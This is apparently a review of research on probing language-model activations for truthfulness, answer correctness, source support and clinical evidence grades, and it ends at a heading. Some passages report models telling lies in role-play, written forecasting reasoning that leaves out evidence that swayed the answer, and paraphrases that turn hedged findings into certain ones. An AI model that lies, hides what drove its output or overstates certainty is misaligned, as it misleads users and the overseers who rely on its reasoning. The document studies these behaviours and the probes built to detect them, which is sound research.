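When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B, using simple sentences and their negations as the pairs, accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave sentences without a "not" an average probability of 0.97 and sentences with one an average of 0.04, so it had learned to detect negation. These probes had a hidden layer, however. Once each group's average activation is subtracted, a linear probe gives both groups the same average score before the final conversion to probabilities, so it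 could hardly have separated them this cleanly. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the linear version, although Levinstein and Herrmann report that they tried a variety of set-ups.

### The dispute over negation

Their objection to Azaria and Mitchell's labelled probes was simpler and more serious. The original statements contained hardly any negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann added some ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun") and tested the probes again. The ranges below cover three layers of LLaMA 30B.

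| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements, no negations in training | Negated statements, negations from the other topic in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The probes in the last column were trained on the original form of every test statement, with its label, and still did little better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had detected a property that correlates with truth in the training data but diverges from it elsewhere. Their candidates include "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe that detects scientific acceptance would do very well on uncontroversial facts but fail on medical reversals.

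A probe with no information about truth would score about 50%, so the probes that scored 37% to 41% had information about truth but used it in reverse. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found evidence that sufficiently large models represent truth linearly, and they favoured the difference in means for finding the truth direction. Their probes also failed on negated statements when trained only on affirmative ones. Training on both kinds from a single topic produced probes that worked on other topics.

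Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain both findings with two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τg + τps,

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for every statement. The vector s is sensitive to polarity: among affirmative statements it points towards the true ones, but among negated statements it points towards the false ones.

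A probe that uses the difference in means over affirmative statements alone points along g + s. Among negated statements, truth moves the activation along g − s, so the probe's reading changes with truth in proportion to (g + s)·(g − s) = |g|² − |s|². If the two vectors are equally long, the probe does no better than chance on negated statements. If s is longer, true negated statements score lower than false ones, and the probe is wrong more often than right. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were not linear, so the derivation doesn't strictly apply to them, but it predicts the pattern they found.

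Bürger and colleagues fitted g and s on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. On an instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B, their classifier reached 94% accuracy on new topics, and ordinary logistic regression trained on the same data did just as well. So on new topics, the balance of the training data matters more than the method. Imbalance may also explain the results in the last column of the table, since Levinstein and Herrmann trained on roughly 16,000 affirmative statements and about 550 negated ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes another explanation, that transfer across negation depends more on the language model than on the probe.

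Separating the two directions helped more on unfamiliar material. On statements joined by "and" or "or", Bürger and colleagues' classifier scored 75% and logistic regression 70%. They also tested lies the model told in role-play, for example as an estate agent selling a termite-infested house. The classifier separated lies from honest replies with 95% accuracy, against 79% for logistic regression. This test included only the 104 of 208 replies that Bürger, sorting by hand, had judged to be unambiguously lies or unambiguously truthful.

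Researchers could fix the probes' problem with negation by adding data. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) warns that other properties that coincide with truth will be harder to remove. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin, Bürger and colleagues (2026) have since found one. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, they had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 replies, which people then checked. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. That comparison is more demanding because a probe can't succeed just by detecting that a conspiracy theorist is speaking.

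### Answers that the model produced

Probes for the correctness of answers follow work by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, who showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability of the reply "True" as a score. This score, P(True), is an output probability and can be computed without access to the activations. They found it reasonably well calibrated, and they also trained classifiers on activations.

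Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared such scores on four models and ten datasets. They let the models answer freely, so a typical reply was a sentence like "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". Earlier probes had mostly used the last token of the reply or the question. Orgad and colleagues used the last token of the answer itself, here "Hartford", which they located with another language model. The table gives the AUROC for separating Mistral-7b-instruct's correct answers from its incorrect ones on trivia questions, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun (Winobias) and mathematics.

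| Score | Trivia | Pronouns | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Lowest logit among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Where the activations are read matters a great deal in this model. In Llama3-8b-instruct, the probe had a small advantage on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.79 for the lowest logit.

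The probe at the end of the question works before the model has begun its answer. Orgad and colleagues take its signal to indicate the model's general ability to answer the question, but it could equally come from properties of the question, such as how obscure its subject is. The signal can't indicate whether a particular answer is correct, because the model may answer the same question correctly in one sample and wrongly in the next.

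Researchers disagree about whether a single direction works for every task. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, argue that one flat boundary may separate truthful from untruthful outputs across tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their datasets and tested them on all the others. They reported the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, which can't fall below 0.5, so the fact that most scores were above 0.5 is weak evidence that the probes transferred. When they subtracted the score that the logits alone achieve, little remained except between tasks that need similar skills. Probes transferred from one set of factual questions to another, and between datasets of common-sense reasoning. A probe trained on correct answers to trivia may therefore not reliably detect correct reasoning about clinical trials.

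Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to identify patterns of error. The probes were good at detecting questions where the model gave more than ten different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model), but much worse at detecting questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). When a correctness probe chose among the 30 answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some categories, including questions that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right. Gains of that size have encouraged the view that models contain knowledge they don't express.

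The wording of the prompt can also distort a correctness probe. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, had each model answer a question and then asked, "Is the proposed answer correct?" A difference-in-means probe at the last layer, just before the reply, reached an AUROC of 0.815. When they asked "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" about the same answers, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.650.

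Jang and colleagues repaired the probe without new labels. For each input, they subtracted the activation under one instruction from the activation under another, which leaves only what the instruction contributed. Across many inputs, these differences lay mostly along a few directions, typically eight. They removed those directions from the probe's weights, w, by replacing w with (I − EEᵀ)w, where the columns of E are the directions. They repeated the procedure for two other judgements, whether one statement follows from another and whether a reply is safe. The scores below are for negated questions, which they left out when estimating E for that task.

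| Task | Original probe | Repaired probe | Probe trained on the negated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Statement follows | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Safe reply | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

Removing the same number of random directions did not help. The disruption arose mainly in later layers and appeared when the meaning of "Yes" and "No" changed, but hardly at all when the model had to reply with letters. The original probe was probably partly detecting the upcoming "Yes". Such a probe agrees with the model's statement partly because it detects the answer the model is about to give, which matters in any study that compares the two.

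Jang and colleagues trained a probe on a model's assessments of its own answers and applied it to the same model's assessments of another model's answers. Its AUROC was within 0.009 of that of a probe trained on the other model's answers. Once the model has been asked to assess an answer, the probe's output depends little on which model wrote it. In this respect, probing for correct answers resembles probing for true statements, which can come from any source.

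### Errors that look like recall

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) examine the repeated wrong answers that Orgad and colleagues' probes had trouble recognising. They argue that activations mainly reveal whether a model is drawing on something it has learned about the subject of a question. If so, a probe should detect errors caused by ignorance but miss those caused by a misleading association.

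In an example from Cheang and colleagues, a model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston guesses "Portland" to complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". Barack Obama's name often occurs near "Chicago" in the training text, and this association can lead the model to write that he was born there, when he was born in Honolulu. The same association lets the model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago". Cheang and colleagues count this as correct, but Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and worked and taught in Chicago, so it is also an error of association. "Chicago" would have been correct if the prompt had been "Barack Obama taught law in the city of".

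To sort real errors into these kinds, Cheang and colleagues intervene in the model. They block attention from the tokens of the subject's name, so that later tokens can't receive information from them, and measure how much the probabilities for the next token change. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P holds the original probabilities, Q the probabilities after blocking, and M the average of the two, it is

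JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M),

which is 0 when nothing changes and ln 2, about 0.69, when P and Q have no outcome in common. Suppose that the model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.8 as Obama's birthplace, and that blocking the name reduces it to 0.1. Treating all other cities as one outcome, the divergence is about 0.28. If "Portland" goes from 0.10 to 0.08 when the model can't use Brenda Johnston's name, the divergence is about 0.0006.

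The cut-off is the average divergence for the questions the model answers correctly. Errors with a higher divergence count as associated and the rest as unassociated. Cheang and colleagues, who call both kinds "hallucinations", used Wikidata to build 12,293 questions about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. LLaMA-3-8B answered 3,506 of them correctly and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

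For each kind of error, Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors and tested them on 200 of each. They also tried two scores that involve no activations. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B:

| Score | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the subject's tokens | 0.91 | 0.65 |
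| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Output probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The difference comes from how a model of this kind answers a factual question. Early layers add the subject's attributes to the vectors for its name, attention in the middle layers carries these to the last token, and later layers extract the answer. When the model has little to add about the subject, the vector at the last token stays close to what the wording of the prompt alone would produce. Vectors for different unassociated errors are therefore similar (their average cosine similarity at layer 25 was about 0.5) and form a cluster that a probe can find. For both correct answers and associated errors, information about the subject makes the vectors less alike (about 0.2 within each group), and the two groups overlap.

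Some of this contrast follows from the sorting, which guarantees that associated errors depend on the subject at least as much as the average correct answer does. Cheang and colleagues respond that they see the same likeness between associated errors and correct answers when they corrupt the activations directly, at the subject or at the last token. That check is useful but not fully independent, because corrupting the subject's activations disturbs much the same flow of information.

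The subject's Wikipedia page views, which can be counted without access to the model, detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the best probe. On associated errors, the last-token probe beat both simple scores, so the activations hold some further information about correctness. However, its AUROC of 0.69 means that when it compares a correct answer with an incorrect one, it rates the incorrect answer as more likely to be correct nearly a third of the time.

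Averages easily hide this weakness, because unassociated errors made up 84% of all errors. A probe with an AUROC of 0.93 on those errors would still score 0.86 overall if it did no better than chance on associated errors. Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors on the least-viewed subjects and about 29% on the most-viewed, so a probe is least reliable on the well-known subjects that people ask about most. Cheang and colleagues asked no medical questions, but a treatment that textbooks praised for years before a trial overturned it also combines a strong association with a false claim.

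Training the model to refuse has the same problem. After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA-3-8B refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

### Uncertainty and incorrectness

In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) study the problem using features, the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B multiple-choice questions and measured uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities for the four options. They counted the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain.

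They then compared each feature's activity across groups of answers. They called a feature an uncertainty feature if it was more active on uncertain correct answers than on confident correct ones, and an incorrectness feature if it was more active on confident wrong answers than on confident correct ones. They called features that met both conditions confounded. In Llama they found 700 features for uncertainty alone, 255 for incorrectness alone and 102 confounded ones.

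Setting a single uncertainty feature to zero lowered accuracy by as much as 10 points. Setting an incorrectness feature to zero typically changed nothing, and classifiers built on the incorrectness features predicted correctness barely better than chance. Patel and colleagues infer that uncertainty and incorrectness are distinct inside the model. A simpler explanation is that many of the 255 features labelled as incorrectness features do not track incorrectness. The study tested thousands of features at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, and only 7.5% of the 255 stayed in their category when the cutoff between confident and uncertain moved to the median. Under either explanation, the result agrees with that of Cheang and colleagues, because telling confident errors from confident correct answers is much the same task as telling associated errors from correct recall.

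Zeroing 55 selected confounded features raised Llama's accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut its average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205. Patel and colleagues present both changes as improvements, but the model was overconfident afterwards. An average entropy of 0.205 implies that its most probable option had an average probability of at least e^−0.205, or 0.81, which is at least 18 points above its accuracy.

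Three confounded features from one layer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787. If the model answered only the 53% of questions it was predicted to get right, its accuracy would rise from 62% to 81%. When Patel and colleagues instead offered it "I don't know" as a fifth option, it declined 9% of the questions and its accuracy rose to 64%. The entropy of the output probabilities alone predicted correctness better than the three features did, with an AUROC of 0.805.

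The signal may be spread more widely in other models. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that no single feature in GPT-2 small explained as much as 6% of the variation in correctness, while linear probes explained more than 35%. Features associated with correct text responded to names, numbers and specific facts, and those associated with incorrect text responded to hedging and abstract concepts. A classifier could detect many of these cues from the words alone.

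## Probes for support by a text in the prompt

Whether a text supports a claim depends only on what the model has just read, namely the claim and the document, premises or news items that are supposed to back it. This differs from whether a statement is true or an answer correct, which depends on facts that may appear nowhere in the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains a 1990 leaflet that recommends hormone therapy because it protects the heart. The leaflet fully supports the claim "hormone therapy protects the heart", although the claim is false and the studies behind it were weak. It gives no support to the claim "hormone therapy raises the risk of stroke", which is true.

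A probe for this kind of support therefore has a different target from a probe for the evidence grade of a clinical claim, which depends on studies outside the prompt. It is also easier to check, because a researcher can keep the claim the same, swap or delete the text, and see whether the probe's output changes.

### Answers and their sources

Many question-answering systems first search for relevant passages and put them in the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model should then answer from the passages, but it often adds things they don't contain. RAGTruth is a public dataset of six models' responses to such prompts, with every unsupported stretch of text marked by hand. In its test set, 9.3% of GPT-4's responses and 55.8% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's contain at least one unsupported stretch.

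Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, used 15,090 of these responses to train probes to detect whether a response contains anything unsupported. They gave the passages, the question and the finished response to a separate model, which they call the observer, whereas earlier probes for this purpose used the activations of the model that wrote the response. The observer processes the text once and generates nothing. They averaged its activations over the response tokens at a layer near the middle, reduced the average to 512 numbers, and fitted a logistic regression.

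Averaging matters because an unsupported detail can occur anywhere in a response. In a comparison on 5,000 training examples, the averaged activations gave AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.80, while the second-to-last token alone gave 0.63 to 0.70. The reduction to 512 numbers guards against memorisation. Without it, and with the default penalty on large weights, the probe on the largest observer had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training examples but only 0.801 on the test set. A stronger penalty worked as well as the reduction.

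On 2,700 test responses, the probes reached AUROCs from 0.879 with the smallest observer, Qwen2.5 3B, to 0.894 with the largest, Qwen2.5 14B. These figures are inflated because they pool three tasks in which the share of responses with unsupported content ranges from 17.8% to 64.3%. A score based only on the task would reach about 0.73. The best probe's average AUROC within tasks is 0.859, which is still strong.

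It is less clear how much of this needs activations. LettuceDetect, a smaller language model fine-tuned on the same dataset to mark unsupported words, uses only the text and reached 0.864 on the pooled test set. It did about as well as the best probe on question answering (0.855 against 0.858) and better on descriptions of structured data (0.897 against 0.880). The probe was clearly better only on summaries (0.838 against 0.746). Averaging the two methods' scores gave 0.924, so each detects some unsupported content that the other misses.

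Asking the observers directly worked much worse. Rathmayr and colleagues asked each of the four observers whether any part of the response lacked support, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. AUROCs ranged from 0.418 (below chance) to 0.728. The comparison favours the probes, which had learned from thousands of labelled examples what the annotators counted as unsupported, while the observers got one untuned question and no examples. But a general reluctance to answer "Yes" can't by itself explain the gap in AUROC.

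The observer reads answers written by other models, and the probe's performance hardly depends on which model wrote them. When Rathmayr and colleagues removed one model's responses from the training data, the AUROC for that model's responses changed by no more than about 0.02 on average. A probe can therefore check answers from a closed model whose activations nobody outside the company can inspect. But the observer's activations reflect a comparison of two texts that any competent reader could make, so they can't show whether the model that wrote an answer had any internal sign that a detail it added was unsupported.

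The probes transferred less well to new material than to new writers. On HaluEval, another dataset, their AUROCs stayed between 0.837 and 0.943 for question answering but fell to between 0.643 and 0.704 for summaries, even though they had been trained on that task. None of the tests covered medical text.

### Documents that help and documents that mislead

An answer can match its source and still be wrong because the source is wrong. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *LLM Microscope* by pairing trivia questions with a document that contained the right answer, a doctored version in which a language model had replaced the right answer with a wrong one, and an unrelated document. LLaMA 3 8B answered 70.8% of the questions correctly without a document, 88.8% with the correct document, 35.8% with the doctored one and 57.9% with the unrelated one.

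They then looked for a sign in the activations of whether a document was helping. Their score is a formula instead of a trained probe, so it needs no labels:

Ψ = ECS − λ · PKS.

ECS, the external context score, measures how much the answer draws on the document. For each token of the answer, it is the cosine similarity between the token's final activation and the average activation of the document tokens that received the most attention. PKS, the parametric knowledge score, measures how much the answer draws on what the model learned in training. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities implied by the activations before and after each feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The constant λ puts the two scores on the same scale. A high Ψ means the document contributes a lot relative to the model's stored knowledge.

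The table gives the share of questions on which each measure was higher with the correct document than with the other one, averaged over four models.

| Measure | Correct against doctored | Correct against unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Activation score Ψ | 79.2% | 84.3% |
| Stated confidence, before answering | 21.4% | 78.6% |
| Stated confidence, after answering | 19.9% | 65.9% |
| Log-probability of the right answer | 84.8% | 76.6% |

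A tie counts as a failure, and a model that writes "95" both times produces a tie. The first column's figures for stated confidence are far below 50%, but they are compatible with models being about equally confident in both cases. Equal confidence would be reasonable if the question is how well the document supports the answer, since the doctored document supports the wrong answer as firmly as the original supports the right one. The second column fits this reading, because stated confidence usually fell when the document was irrelevant.

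The activation score probably separates the first pair because a doctored document conflicts with facts the model has memorised. If so, the score detects agreement between the document and the model's stored knowledge, which is useful for catching a bad source but doesn't measure support. It should fail on questions the model has learned nothing about. The last row of the table doesn't help in practice, because computing the probability of the right answer requires knowing that answer.

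### Conclusions and their premises

Logic offers a cleaner test because a conclusion either follows from its premises or doesn't, so nobody has to judge the label. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) wrote out 30 proof patterns in each of 20 subject areas, making 600 sets of premises. Each set came with its true conclusion and a false one that differed by a single edit, usually a switch between affirming and denying. The model had to answer only YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed.

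Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES all 1,200 times and so scored 50%. But a linear probe on its layer 18 activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Villuri and colleagues tested the probe only on proof patterns left out of its training.

Most of this signal also reached the model's output. The logit for YES minus the logit for NO, called the margin, ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, and here the margin was always positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a cutoff of 2.93 instead, which raised accuracy on new proof patterns from 50% to 81.0%. This cutoff would separate a valid conclusion with a margin of 3.4 from an invalid one with a margin of 2.5, whereas the model would answer YES to both. Putting four worked examples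 in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4%, mainly by centring the margins on zero while leaving their order largely unchanged.

Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, accuracy fell as the margins moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. A new cutoff doesn't fix every failure. When the answer labels were arbitrary letters instead of meaningful words, the margin of Qwen3 4B had an AUROC as low as 0.03, which means its ranking was almost completely reversed.

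The probe's 0.964 only partly measures support by the premises, because some false conclusions sound odd on their own and a probe can detect that without any logic. A probe still scored 0.817 with the premises deleted from the prompt and 0.828 with premises from a different problem, compared with 0.962 with the right premises. Negated conclusions were the easiest to spot without premises (0.933). The best evidence that the model relates the conclusion to the premises comes from 46 false conclusions that swap who does what to whom but otherwise keep the same words. The probe scored 0.915 on these with the premises and only 0.592 without them.

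Villuri and colleagues also built a task in which the conclusion alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to determine whether it ends up at a given position. The false positions are the true endpoints of other paths, so a probe scores exactly 0.500 without the moves. With two or three moves, the probe on Qwen3-0.6B reached 0.704 and the margin 0.587. With four to six moves, they reached only 0.581 and 0.538. On this task, a probe can decode whether the moves support the conclusion only to the extent that the model can work it out without writing down any steps.

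*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar decline in a larger model. Qwen3.5-9B also answered "yes" to nearly all the problems that the study probed, while a linear probe could read the right answer almost perfectly when the chain of premises was short. On reworded versions of the problems, the probe's AUROC at layer 26 fell from 0.98 for chains of length 16 to 0.75 at length 64 and 0.54 at length 256. A nonlinear probe or one at another layer might have done better on the long chains, but these results are no evidence that the model had solved them.

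Current models usually answer better than chance. On Villuri and colleagues' task, Qwen3-4B was right 93.2% of the time, and its probe scored only slightly higher than its margin (0.989 against 0.979). *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) studied arguments in which the believability of the conclusion varied independently of whether it followed. Models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families judged validity correctly in about 81% to 91% of cases without writing out any reasoning.

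A valid argument can have an unbelievable conclusion. For example, if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, then penguins can fly. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that in their remaining errors, the models leaned towards calling arguments with believable conclusions valid and those with unbelievable conclusions invalid, as people do. Validity and plausibility were each linearly decodable inside the models, and their directions were strongly aligned. A probe for whether a text supports a claim can therefore easily detect whether the claim sounds true instead, unless the training data separate the two.

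### News articles and forecasts

In most real uses, the text in the prompt makes a claim more or less likely without settling it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B further trained to predict events. The model's prompt contains a question and usually five news articles. The model writes out its reasoning, then an answer and its estimate of the probability that the answer is right.

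Their probes predict whether the forecast will prove correct, so they concern support only indirectly. Correctness was related to support, though. The model was right on 86% to 94% of the questions whose articles contained the correct answer and on 26% to 33% of the others. A probe at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, reached an AUROC of about 0.76.

The probe that Sarfati and colleagues chose for further use, applied late in the reasoning, ranked forecasts no better than the model's stated probability did (0.756 against 0.758). It was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 against 0.093. When the model stated a probability of about 0.75, for instance, its forecasts were correct only 44% of the time. The probe had an advantage in calibration because it had been trained on the outcomes of thousands of forecasts, while the stated probabilities had not been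 adjusted in the same way. In two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, the probes also ranked forecasts better, by about 0.09 to 0.10. After Sarfati and colleagues removed cases in which the reasoning had revealed the answer or the probability, this ranking advantage remained clear only in GLM-4.5-Air.

In a second experiment, Sarfati and colleagues tested support directly by removing one article at a time from 354 prompts and measuring how far the model's stated probability moved, averaged over three runs. It moved by more than 0.05 in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460 cases (23%), the wording of the model's reasoning changed no more than it does between two runs of the same prompt. They conclude that the written reasoning often leaves out evidence that influenced the forecast.

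The true share may well be lower than 23%. An average of three runs varies by chance, so some of the 460 shifts probably had nothing to do with the missing article, and we would expect unchanged reasoning in those cases. Word overlap is also a crude measure, because a trace could drop one decisive sentence and remain similar overall. When Sarfati and colleagues inserted a misleading article instead, the reasoning showed the article's influence much more often. The model followed the article and cited it on 81.2% of 489 questions, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

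The probe's output changed along with the forecast. Over both experiments, the size of its change had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the change in stated probability, and the direction of the two changes agreed in 83.6% of cases. In the 107 cases with unchanged reasoning, it agreed in 78.5%. Sarfati and colleagues describe the probe as a lie detector and contrast the 0.565 with a correlation of 0.215 for changes in the reasoning text. But the 0.215 covers only the removals, while the 0.565 also includes the misleading articles, most of which swayed the forecast. The agreement is also less surprising than the term "lie detector" suggests, because the activations also produce the stated probability. The probe indicates that the forecast moved, which a reader can already see from the stated probability, but doesn't identify the article that moved it.

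A test on the 32B version of the forecaster suggests why its forecast can change without much change in its reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues made it answer without reasoning. It gave the same answer as with reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and its stated confidence for each question was also nearly the same (rank correlation 0.90). Full reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points of accuracy. The articles may mostly fix the forecast before the reasoning begins.

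### Certainty in paraphrases

Authors mark the strength of their evidence with words such as "may", "suggests" and "is compatible with". A model that restates a text should keep these qualifiers even if it has no estimate of its own of how likely the claim is. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this. In one example, a radiology report listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for a finding on a chest X-ray, and Qwen3 8B's paraphrase presented the disease as the definite explanation.

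Belem and colleagues gave five models 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged which version of each sentence expressed more certainty, without being told which was the original. It judged every pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second text. People don't agree well on such judgements, but on 240 pairs the model's judgements correlated better with the average of 129 human annotators (0.47) than a typical annotator's did (0.34).

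When the models paraphrased scientific findings, they changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of sentences, depending on the model. For radiology sentences, the range was 24% to 38%. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but on the radiology sentences Llama 3.3 70B lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

The changes can accumulate. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of radiology sentences with more certainty than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. The share with less certainty hardly changed in any of the five models, so errors in the two directions did not cancel out. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. Radiology sentences contain about three times as many hedges per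 100 words as the scientific findings, so later rounds have more to remove, but the study did not establish that this is the cause.

Paraphrases of scientific findings became about as likely to raise the certainty of a finding as to lower it when an explicit instruction to preserve certainty was added to instructions to keep the meaning and invent nothing. About 40% of the sentences still changed in certainty.

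Belem and colleagues measured only text, not activations, so their results don't show whether a model that turned "may" into "is" had failed to encode the hedge or had encoded it and then written a stronger word. Probing for the hedge while the model paraphrases could distinguish these cases. The researchers did test one possible cause by asking the models how far they supported or opposed each scientific claim. The answers were almost unrelated to whether the paraphrase became more or less certain (a rank correlation of about −0.1).

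## Clinical evidence grades in activations and in answers

A document can fully support a claim even when the studies behind them are poor. In June 2026, Tayebi Arasteh tested whether a model's activations carry information about the quality of those studies. The study compared a probe for the evidence grade of a clinical claim with the grade the same model gave when asked.

### Six sources and four grades

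Tayebi Arasteh used a program to collect 45,134 clinical claims from six public sources. Two of the sources have no evidence grades and were used in other parts of the study. Evidence Inference, which records whether trials found an increase, a decrease or no difference, supplied 19,670 claims, and EBM-NLP, a set of annotated trial abstracts, supplied 4,853. The other four sources supplied 20,611 graded claims.

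| Source | Median length | High | Moderate | Low | Very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer | 22 words | 0 | 4,970 | 9,945 | 4,955 |
| Medical reversals | 130 words | 395 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Community Preventive Services Task Force | 15 words | 106 | 68 | 50 | 0 |
| USPSTF | 9 words | 12 | 35 | 7 | 68 |

The Community Preventive Services Task Force is a US panel that assesses public health programmes, such as asthma lessons in schools. Programmes it recommends on strong evidence get a grade of high, those it recommends on sufficient evidence get moderate, and those with insufficient evidence get low.

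Trialstreamer supplies 96% of the graded claims, so most of the results depend on its labels, which are bands of an automated risk-of-bias score. Most trials score well, and a fixed cut-off would have put nearly all of them in one grade. Tayebi Arasteh therefore split the trials by rank into the top quarter, the middle half and the bottom quarter. As a result, a trial's grade depends on which other trials are in the collection. The middle half is graded "low", so about half of all graded claims have that grade.

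The 22 models have between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters, and all are open-weight, since a probe needs access to the activations. Twelve are general-purpose models, six had further training on medical text, and four were trained on the outputs of other models to write out their reasoning. Tayebi Arasteh lists the absence of closed commercial models among the study's limitations.

### One claim by two routes

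A typical Trialstreamer claim reads "Polished surfaces showed insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces". Its label is very low.

The probe, fitted on 14,425 other claims, turns the activation at the sentence's last token into a probability for each grade. For example, it might give 0.45 for very low, 0.35 for low, 0.18 for moderate and 0.02 for high. Very low is the most probable grade, so the probe's prediction is correct. The claim's expected rank, counting very low as 1 and high as 4, is 1.77.

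To get the stated grade, the same model receives the claim with an instruction to rate the strength of the evidence and answer with exactly one of the four grades. It always continues with the most probable token, and a program then searches the reply for a grade. If this model replies "Moderate", the answer is wrong. (The probabilities and the reply are invented for illustration.)

Tayebi Arasteh ran both routes on all 3,093 test claims and used two prompts to get the stated grade. One prompt contained only the instruction and the claim. The other also contained eight graded examples from the training set, two for each grade.

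### The probes' results and the stated grades

The probes' AUROCs ranged from 69.5 to 75.7, with a median of 71.8. In the median model, the expected rank had a Spearman correlation of 0.372 with the grade, so the probe ordered the claims clearly better than chance but far from accurately.

Probes on different models tended to rank the claims similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.393 across all 231 pairs of models. If the probes' rankings were related only through the grade, we would expect a correlation of about 0.372², or 0.14, so the probes must also share many of their mistakes. This is probably because they respond to the same words, since word counts alone predicted the grade better than the activations did.

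The stated grades were much worse. The table gives medians, with the probe's figures taken from models that gave usable stated grades.

| Measure | Probe | Stated grade, no examples | Stated grade, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact grade correct | 47.1% | 22.2% | 21.8% |
| Rank correlation with the grade | 0.342 | −0.034 | 0.075 |

Without examples, accuracy ranged from 11.7% for Med42-70B to 38.8% for Meditron-7B, both medical models. The gap in accuracy between the probe and the stated grade averaged 25.4 percentage points without examples and 27.4 with them. In a typical comparison, only the probe was right on 1,126 claims, and only the stated grade was right on 354.

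These figures leave out several models. Tayebi Arasteh kept a model's stated grades only if at least half of its replies contained a recognisable grade and no single grade made up more than 80% of the recognisable grades. Six models failed this test without examples (four of the six Qwen3 models and two of the reasoning models), and seven failed it with examples.

Tayebi Arasteh argues that leaving out these models, if anything, understates the gap. Whether it does depends on how the models failed. Any model that didn't answer in the required format would have scored badly, but one that answered "low" every time would have been right on 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims.

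### What the accuracy gap measures

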